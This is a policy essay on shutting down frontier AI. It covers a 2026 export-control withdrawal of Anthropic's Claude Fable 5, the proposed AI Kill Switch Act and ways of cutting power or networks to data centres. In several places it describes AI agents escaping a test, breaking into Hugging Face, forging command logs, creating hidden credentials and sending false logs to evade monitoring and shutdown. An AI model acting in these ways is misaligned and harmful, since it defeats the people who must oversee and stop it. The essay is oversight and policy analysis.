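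Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', could supply the missing information. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI followed. They could check that a company ran its tests properly and keep a copy of the original baseline so that nobody could reset it unnoticed. They could also confirm to a rival that a promised pause was real without revealing trade secrets. METR's work at Anthropic has already produced one figure that a tripwire could use. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

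Evaluators have received narrower access than promised, according to thezvi, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission may also hesitate to embarrass it, as the investigators of the July breach admitted about their own report.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, encourages similar outside scrutiny. But Trump called it "morally binding", and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common* describes it as relying on self-regulation. Violating the accord by ignoring evaluators would therefore not in itself break the law.

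Amodei now wants legislation that would let public agencies or licensed outside testers block a model's training or deployment. Pause thresholds could then be enforced by people who don't profit from the model. OpenAI's essay, published a few hours later, relies on agreement between developers and gives governments no specific role.

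## The government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already forced a developer to withdraw models, without the kind of law Amodei wants. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order stayed in force for 18 days.

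Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. It released Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems on the same day. The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards.

### Less than seven hours

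Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to act before they issued the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a digest of press reports, gives a milder account, in which Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment. In both accounts, officials had failed to persuade Anthropic by Friday afternoon.

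The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. By midnight the company had disabled both models worldwide, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. The shutdown also covered access sold through other companies. The Indian Express' *You might not be able to use Anthropic’s Fable 5. Here’s why* reports that Amazon's cloud business confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions. New sessions moved to another model, often the older Claude Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable ended with an error, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. An agent halfway through a task on Fable would therefore have lost its model.

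| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order | – |
| 12 June, by midnight | Both models are off worldwide | Under 7 hours |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US institutions use Mythos | 14 days |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order | 18 days |
| 1 July | Fable returns for users worldwide | 19 days |

In the clearing model, a bulk action this fast beats the 20 teams once 28 agents have defected. But those hours aren't a full response time, because they exclude the time to detect a defection and decide to act, and no agent had defected.

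### Export law and a chatbot's answers

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are private, take effect at once and need no public consultation. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

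The order's legal basis is shaky. Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but he applied the order to every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the main difficulty is how the law defines an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model weights. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers. The essay finds this reply weak because the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

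Rozenshtein is more generous and thinks some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if those controls clearly covered it already.

No court settled the question. Legion, a company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The ordinary way to restore access was through the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Anthropic could apply for a licence on the department's website, and the order ran until the department replaced or withdrew it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains. Jeffrey Kessler,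 who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. Four members of the House, from both parties, asked Lutnick in writing what would end the restriction and who could decide to end it (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

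### Contested evidence

Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Sacks said the bypass enabled a working cyber weapon. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. Kessler said Commerce had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and referred questions about the analysis to its testing centre, CAISI.

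Anthropic disputed the evidence from the first evening, writing in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. After two weeks of tests, it reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the software flaws attributed to Fable in Amazon's report. If that is right, the order removed little of the danger, because those models all stayed available. The government might answer that a bypass which exposes one ability could later expose worse ones. The public evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic supplied most of it. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

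### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos again. He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users complaining of restricted coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. According to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote that the company had also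 agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models. Mint's *Why America's AI policy mustn’t be opaque* objects that the agreements behind the reversal remain largely a mystery. The next developer to receive such a letter therefore can't know what would satisfy Commerce.

The order also affected developers that received no letter. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the administration had approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools" at its disposal if they don't voluntarily share their models before release.

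### Precision against speed

The rule Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in certain countries. He widened the target to all foreigners, and Anthropic widened it to everyone. Each step made the order quicker to carry out but less precise. Nationality was also a poor guide to the danger, because a bypass works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy.

Suppose 1,000 of Anthropic's million users were dangerous, and the company needed ten days to build a reliable check to identify them. If it shut off access for everyone during those ten days, harmless users would lose 9.99 million days of use, while if it left access on, dangerous users would gain 10,000 days. The shutdown is the better choice if a dangerous user does more than 999 times as much harm in a day as a harmless user gains. That ratio stays the same if the check takes a hundred days, so a longer wait makes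 a wrong choice more harmful but doesn't change which choice is better. An official does need a rough estimate of the number of dangerous users, and neither Lutnick nor Kessler has publicly given one.

A government can also cut off everyone's access first, then restore it to people on a list. Commerce eventually did this with Mythos, but took 14 days to approve the first institutions. In the meantime, the people defending computer systems lost a tool for that work, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries lost cyber capabilities. If officials had listed hospitals, power companies and security teams beforehand, they could have restored their access the same night. An identity system for agents and their owners would allow a narrower cut-off from the start, provided that services check it.

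### What the order did not test

The case shows that a developer that hosts its own model and obeys a government order can stop every customer's access in a single step. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka stresses that the withdrawal happened with no administrative process and no time for litigation.

Customers could reach Fable only through servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners. If Anthropic had published the weights, anyone with a copy and enough computers could have kept using it, and the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic also found that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, and a letter from Lutnick would have little effect on that model's Chinese developer.

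Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied. It had strong reasons to settle, since it faced criminal penalties, had been valued at $965 billion and was preparing to go public. A developer based abroad or expecting to win in court might have left the model running. There was also no resistance from agents, because the worry was what people might do with the models.

The order also restricted access by foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could lawfully have kept running both models internally. Leaving internal use unrestricted matters a great deal when agents defect. About two weeks before the July breach, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, but this did not affect the copies running in its own tests.

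### The price of switching off a three-day-old model

Legion told the court that it had lost its central development tool "instantaneously", and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. This litigant's claim is probably exaggerated, since Legion's competitors had lost Fable too. A precise order might have hurt Legion more, because its Canadian developers would have lost access while American rivals kept theirs.

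Other customers may have depended on Fable without choosing to. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that some companies' software automatically adopts the latest model, and that sales platforms, coding tools and autonomous agents may contain calls to it. Britain's AI minister said the pause had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. Business Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* describes a push in India for home-grown models.

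Customers had been able to use the model for only three days before the withdrawal, and every other Anthropic model stayed available. Even so, within two weeks the government faced a lawsuit, questions from both parties in Congress and complaints from allies. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could weaken confidence in the American AI industry. The same order would be far more disruptive once firms depended on the model.

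Suppose a flaw in a model could cause $20bn of harm, and an official could prevent it by shutting the model down for 18 days. Each day without the model costs the economy $50m in the first year, and this cost grows by 60% a year as people come to depend on the model. The official orders the shutdown only if the expected harm is larger than the cost of the shutdown. These figures are illustrative, as is the assumption in the last column that a fallback model can do 80% of the lost work.

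| Year | Cost of an 18-day shutdown | Chance of harm needed to justify it | Chance needed with a fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.9bn | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 2 | $1.4bn | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| 3 | $2.3bn | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| 4 | $3.7bn | 18.4% | 3.7% |
| 5 | $5.9bn | 29.5% | 5.9% |

To order a shutdown in the first year, an official has to believe the chance of harm is above 4.5%, and a disputed report and a worried phone call might persuade her. In the fifth year she has to believe it is nearly 30%, and she is unlikely to get evidence that strong in one afternoon. So she doesn't give the order, even though the developer could still turn the model off before midnight. Gradual erosion can make a shutdown power politically unusable without anyone weakening it. Developers can make the same calculation, so the threat Kessler described would also lose force.

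### Fallback models and rehearsals

The losses from a withdrawal can grow more slowly if there is a fallback model. On the night of the order, Anthropic moved new sessions to Opus 4.8, using a route that already regularly carried Fable's blocked requests to that model. In the table, a fallback that does 80% of the work lowers the required chance of harm in year 5 from 29.5% to 5.9%, which is below the year 2 figure without a fallback.

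But a fallback that always covers the same share of a growing cost only postpones the problem, in this example by about three and a half years. To keep the cost of a shutdown at its first-year level of $180m, the fallback would have to do 97% of the lost work by year 5. Without practice, its share is more likely to fall, because firms tune their tools to the newer model and forget how to run without it. Greenberg Traurig also notes that firms may first need to check a substitute against their internal policies, their promises to customers and the rules of their sector.

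A regulator could address this by requiring large deployers to rehearse a shutdown, switching off their main model for an hour every quarter. Even if each hour cost as much as an hour of unplanned shutdown, the four rehearsals would cost $8.3m in the first year. If the fallback works only because of the rehearsals, they would save $720m in an 18-day shutdown, so they are worth it when the yearly chance of such a shutdown is above about 1.2%. Officials could also use the measured cost of switching the model off instead of estimates from companies that want it left on.

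In a sudden break, a fallback can fail by sharing the fault, which is quite possible given the similarities that Ross and colleagues found between models from different companies. It can also fail by letting a defecting agent continue. If software replaces Fable with Opus 4.8 mid-task, the agent can keep its instructions, stored notes and logins. That does no harm if the fault was in Fable, but if it was in a message that another agent had left, as on the board in July, the replacement will read the same message. Deployers should therefore start the fallback with fresh credentials and without the old notes until someone has checked them, even though this slows recovery.

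## Shutdown powers in the AI Kill Switch Act

The export law behind the June order against Anthropic contains no test for when a model is dangerous enough to switch off. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) sums up Rozenshtein's criticism that the United States has enormous power over frontier models but no coherent legal framework for using it. On 23 July, six weeks after the order, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create such a framework. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after certain incidents.

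Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, he can try again from a stronger position, because he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority that month.

### Which companies and models

Lieu's office published a print of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dated 13 July, ten days before he introduced the bill. Press accounts of the introduced version give the same thresholds and penalties, though smaller details may have changed.

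The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100m at current US cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500m from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

If a court applied the revenue test model by model, the law would not cover the newest models until at least the January after their release. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, for example, both came out in 2026, so neither had any revenue in 2025. Counting revenue from all of a company's expensive models together would close this gap. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would run the scheme for the department, could settle the question, because it has to update both definitions within 90 days and then every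 year.

The yearly update is also necessary because computing gets cheaper. If cloud prices fell by 30% a year, computing power that costs $150m today would cost $73.5m in two years. A model built with it at that price would fall outside the bill, however dangerous it was, unless CISA lowered the cost threshold. Developers that only publish model weights for download probably fall outside the bill too, since they don't host anything.

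### Four things a company must be able to do

CISA would have to require each company to keep four technical capabilities:

- Stop inference, which means that the model no longer produces output.
- End users' access, which cuts off customers but could leave the model running inside the company.
- Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky.
- Shut the system down.

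Suspending a pattern of use is the most interesting of these powers because it would allow a narrower bulk action. In July, for example, a block on any agent that used the package store to send messages might have singled out the agents on the message board, even though all the test agents shared a login.

CISA would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company first slows a model, disables one of its abilities, or moves customers to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

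The bill does not require anyone to test the switch, though CISA might choose to require drills in its rules. A violation that results from a "technical defect" also doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could therefore argue that it owed no penalty as long as it repaired the switch within that time.

### What counts as an incident

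The Secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100m in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and getting at its own weights without permission.

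Three of the four kinds of incident that trigger the power require no harm, so Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* is too narrow in describing the power as applying when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. Read literally, the loss-of-control clause could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to finish its task sooner. With millions of agents at work, such incidents would probably happen every day. The restraint on the Secretary would then be the requirement that an order be proportionate to the incident.

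None of this applies to incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

### Would the July breach have qualified?

The agents' behaviour fits the definition well. They broke into another company's systems, which OpenAI never intended, and some forged the record of their commands. Nobody died, but the definition does not require deaths.

But ExploitGym was a structured test, and about 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not offer to anyone. Broadband Breakfast raises both problems. The remaining attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell but which may fail the revenue test.

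A government lawyer could reasonably argue that the attack on a third party's servers happened outside the test, even though it began inside. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents had left theirs. However, the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, and this argument does not address the unreleased model. The breach that prompted the bill would probably not have triggered it. To cover such a breach, the bill would have to count any conduct that reaches systems outside the test and include models that a company uses only internally.

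Even under an amended bill, a shutdown order would have come too late to stop the attack. An order has to name a company, and nobody knew whose agents were responsible until 20 July, the day OpenAI contained them. The bill might have helped more in the following days. Once a company confirms that it has carried out an order, CISA must check this through an audit, an inspection or the company's operating data. Inspectors might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

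### Who gives the order, and who can overturn it

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, decides whether to use the shutdown powers after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom has a veto. The Homeland Security Secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", so a credible warning is not enough. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk". But Lieu's bill also allows action before any damage, perhaps long before, because it counts a model hiding something from its monitors as an incident.

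The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would also have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has complied, all "as soon as practicable".

| Step | Deadline | What happens to the order |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | It stays in force |
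| The Secretary answers | 5 days after the request | It stays in force if the Secretary refuses or doesn't answer |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington for review | 60 days after the order | The bill has no automatic suspension |

A company could therefore wait a week for an answer from the official who shut it down, and the court has no deadline. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and an order that short could easily end before judges ruled on it. The bill doesn't specify when an order expires or what would end it, and it gives customers no right to challenge one.

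Penalties reach $2m a day for ordinary violations and $20m a day for violating the emergency provisions, in both cases after notice and a hearing. The higher fine comes to $7.3bn a year, which may not deter a company whose model brings in more than that. The Secretary can also ask the attorney general to sue, and most companies would find a court order much harder to ignore than a fine.

### Adding up the hours in a sudden break

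The table estimates how long an order under the bill would take to stop defecting agents. It uses nine days for detection because OpenAI took that long to contain its agents after they entered Hugging Face. The fifteen days for reporting is the longest the bill allows after the company learns of an incident, and the seven hours is roughly how long Anthropic needed to withdraw Fable. The other figures are guesses, because the bill sets no deadline for consultation or for the order.

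| Stage | Everything goes well | Detection takes as long as in July | Detection is slow and so is everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company notices | 1 hour | 9 days | 9 days |
| The company reports | 1 hour | 1 hour | 15 days |
| The Secretary consults and decides | 4 hours | 4 hours | 2 days |
| The order reaches the company | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 day |
| The company complies | 7 hours | 7 hours | 7 hours |
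| Total | 14 hours | 9 days 13 hours | 27 days 7 hours |
| 100 agents, growing by 20% a day, become | 111 | 570 | about 14,500 |

Even in the best case, a shutdown under the Act takes slightly longer than the agents needed to spread through Hugging Face. Most of the delay comes from detection and reporting. Consultation adds little unless officials are slow to decide. Congress could shorten the reporting period with little downside, but detection depends on how closely companies monitor their own agents.

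A company that notices the defection can also stop its agents without waiting for the Secretary's order, so the order helps only if the company refuses, hesitates or misses some copies. If models from three developers defected together, the Secretary would have to deal with three companies, some of which might not yet know about the defection.

If the incident is that a model sabotaged its own shutdown, the Secretary would be ordering the company to do what it had just tried and failed to do. Somebody would then need a way to stop the machines from outside, which the bill does not require.

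### Damage that never reaches $100m

If agents running on one model overpaid invoices by $100,000 a year at each of 2,000 firms, the total annual loss would be $200m, twice the bill's threshold. But each firm would see only its own loss, and the bill doesn't specify whether 2,000 separate mistakes can count as one incident. The loss-of-control clause wouldn't apply if the agents were trying to do the task properly but did it badly.

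The Act is harder to apply to the loan officer who stops reading her agent's proposals. The agent does what the bank asked, without hiding anything or resisting anyone. Human control has weakened, but there is no incident to report and nothing for the Secretary to order.

The bill does better against small defections. The loss-of-control clause sets no minimum size, so companies would have to report even minor cases within 15 days, and CISA could see whether they were becoming more frequent. CISA could also respond in proportion, for example by having a company suspend one account or disable one ability. The reporting duty may therefore do more against gradual erosion than the shutdown power does. However, the bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never learn of a rise in cases that CISA ignored.

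### Three other designs

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Duty to test the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | None |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Left to the company | The company | None reported |
| California's proposal | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials, if the company can't or won't act | Periodic independent tests |
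| UK amendment | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | Secretary of State | Regular exercises at data centres |

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He suggested instead that a bipartisan committee study the risks, but Kennedy refused.

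Paul's objection is much weaker against Lieu's bill, whose cost and revenue thresholds exclude nearly all such software. Kennedy's plan keeps the government away from the controls, but its main weakness is that it would probably have changed nothing in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could already stop its own agents. Its staff let the test run continue after the 27 June alert, and during the July attack the company didn't know that its agents were responsible.

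California's proposal comes from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state report that also recommends the 48-hour reporting deadline. The developer would have to contain the problem first, and the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once and stay in force during judicial review, though the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance. Lieu's bill has no equivalent of the last two duties.

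California's plan also includes testing. Al Bayan reports that companies would prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, covering training runs, autonomous agents and customers' access. Independent bodies would regularly check that a model can't resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. The value of these tests depends on who runs them, and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes METR employee Rif Saurous, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. The article therefore suggests that the state might assign auditors to companies.

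According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), independent assessment would cover training, development and deployment, so the proposal appears to reach unreleased models like the one in July. But it is only a recommendation, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact it until 7 December. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to shut down.

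Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister turn off AI systems or the data centres that host them. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data-centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. They could reopen only after fixing the problem and setting up monitoring. A minister could stop a model without its developer's help, which none of the American proposals clearly allows. The minister would have to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could go to the High Court, though a sudden break in human control might leave no time for that.

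A British order would also do little about a model running in Virginia. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that peers made a similar call in September, and covers the argument that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the government resisted the version Lord Clement-Jones proposed in the House of Lords, replying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". On 19 October the government tabled a milder amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats.

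### Who decides, what goes off, and when

Critics of these plans have focused on who would control a shutdown. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

Lieu's bill clearly gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult two other officials. The President can dismiss all three, so the consultation is not an independent check. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

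There is some reason to worry that the government would misuse a shutdown power. Earlier in 2026 it tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Lawfare calls legally dubious. A federal judge found that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*. That dispute was about government contracts, not a shutdown, and the finding shows that courts can push back. But a company can survive losing some contracts during a months-long lawsuit, while a shutdown of its main product would hurt it much sooner.

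An administration could also abuse the power by not using it. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order but does not have to, so she could spare a company that the President likes. According to WLRN, Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and a Secretary who shared that view might never find an incident serious enough to justify an order.

The bill is vaguer about what a company would have to shut down. "Covered technology" could mean one model, a family of models or every product built on them. In July, OpenAI needed nine days to find all the copies of a single family, so an order that didn't define its target would leave the company to guess which systems it covered.

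Justification is hardest to judge under the loss-of-control clause. The clause covers so many trivial events that a hostile Secretary could usually find one, and the word "proportionate" would then be the company's only protection. A narrower clause, limited for instance to agents that reach outside systems or disable their monitors, would leave less room for pretexts and still cover what happened in July.

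CyberScoop published a different objection, that a compulsory switch is a built-in weakness. The article compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with guaranteed access for the US government, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The comparison only partly works, because companies that host their own models can already turn them off and the bill wouldn't give the government its own key. Still, an attacker who gained control of even a well-built switch could shut down a model that hospitals rely on.

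Lieu and Moran have mostly made the general case for their bill. Lieu called it "imperative" that the government have clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models, and Moran said stewardship means people keep the ability to control what they build (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*). In a CNBC interview on 6 August, Lieu argued that continuing hacks by AI agents made the bill urgent (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Neither argument addresses the worry about abuse. The better replies are in the bill, which requires proportionate orders, a report to Congress after each order, and access to a court.

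Those protections all apply after the shutdown, and the report to Congress has no deadline. Congress could make orders expire, for example after seven days, unless a judge renewed them. The Secretary could still act within hours, but keeping a model off for 18 days, as in June, would require a judge to approve two renewals.

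## Cutting off power, networks and chips

The AI Kill Switch Act relies on companies to carry out shutdown orders. If a company refuses, or no longer controls the copy causing trouble, someone outside the company has to stop the machines. One option is to cut the power, although powerful AI systems run across many computers and have no single plug, as Axios notes in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published in October by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power fast enough.

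### Six ways to stop an agent

The study orders the possible responses in six steps. A power cut comes last because it costs the most and is the least precise.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the agent | Developer or deployer | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Take it off the network or revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has logins that nobody knows about |
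| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force others to disconnect the facility from the internet | Network companies, internet exchanges, the building's operator | They miss one connection, or the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
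| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

OpenAI was able to stop its agents in July with the first three responses because it controlled the machines they ran on. The later responses matter when the developer is unwilling or unable to act, when an agent is using the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or when people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

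Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable agent could cause all of these failures at once by deceiving or threatening the people in charge. If each of the first five responses independently had a 10% chance of failing, all five would fail in one case out of 100,000. But false logs could mislead the developer, the data centre operator and the judge all at once, so the real chance could be much higher.

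### A commercial agent on rented machines

The study's main scenario is a campaign of cyber extortion rather than a threat to civilisation. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model whose weights are not public, trains it further for commercial cyber work, and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre shared with other companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities. It demands payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders.

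Monitoring fails because the agent sends the firm false logs. Revoking the agent's credentials fails because it has created more under the firm's verified billing account, and nobody has a complete list. The developer can't shut the model down either. The developer's licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives it no control over the agent or the machines.

The data centre's operator could probably switch off the firm's machines without harming other tenants. But the firm pays its bills, its records look normal, and it might sue if the accusation were wrong. A court order would protect the operator, but getting one takes time. Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if private companies don't act voluntarily, and that a grid disconnection is at best a weak backstop.

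Parts of this hypothetical scenario have already happened. In July, OpenAI's agents used stolen logins, and some forged the record of their commands. The behaviour of the firm in the scenario is the least certain part, because a firm that believed the first warning from a hospital could switch off the machines it rents.

### Why the machines may keep running

The study identifies five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

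Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Virginia alone has had at least three such events. *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, a blog post by alchristie, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that faults on high-voltage lines caused about 70 data centres there to switch to backup power in July 2024, and about 40 in February 2025. In July 2026, data centres switched to backup power after a line fault in Ashburn, and demand on the grid fell by more than 3 gigawatts almost instantly, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026).

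An official who cuts a data center's grid connection might have to wait a day or two for the machines to stop, because backup power is designed to keep them running. Batteries usually carry the load until diesel generators start, and many sites store enough fuel to run the generators for that long.

Some sites will hardly need the grid. To stop a site with its own gas turbines, officials would have to shut off its gas supply. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4bn in gas turbines at its sites. It also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that up to 58% of data centres' power would have to come from alternative sources if they kept expanding at the current rate without drawing more from the grid.

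Cutting off many sites at once could also harm other customers on the grid, because power plants can fail when demand suddenly drops. The Virginia events of 2024 and 2025 each removed less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, and the grid operator managed both. One of its executives worried about losing 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts, and the July 2026 event exceeded 3,000. Disconnecting a single 50-megawatt building would not be a problem, but a utility would have to disconnect a large cluster in stages.

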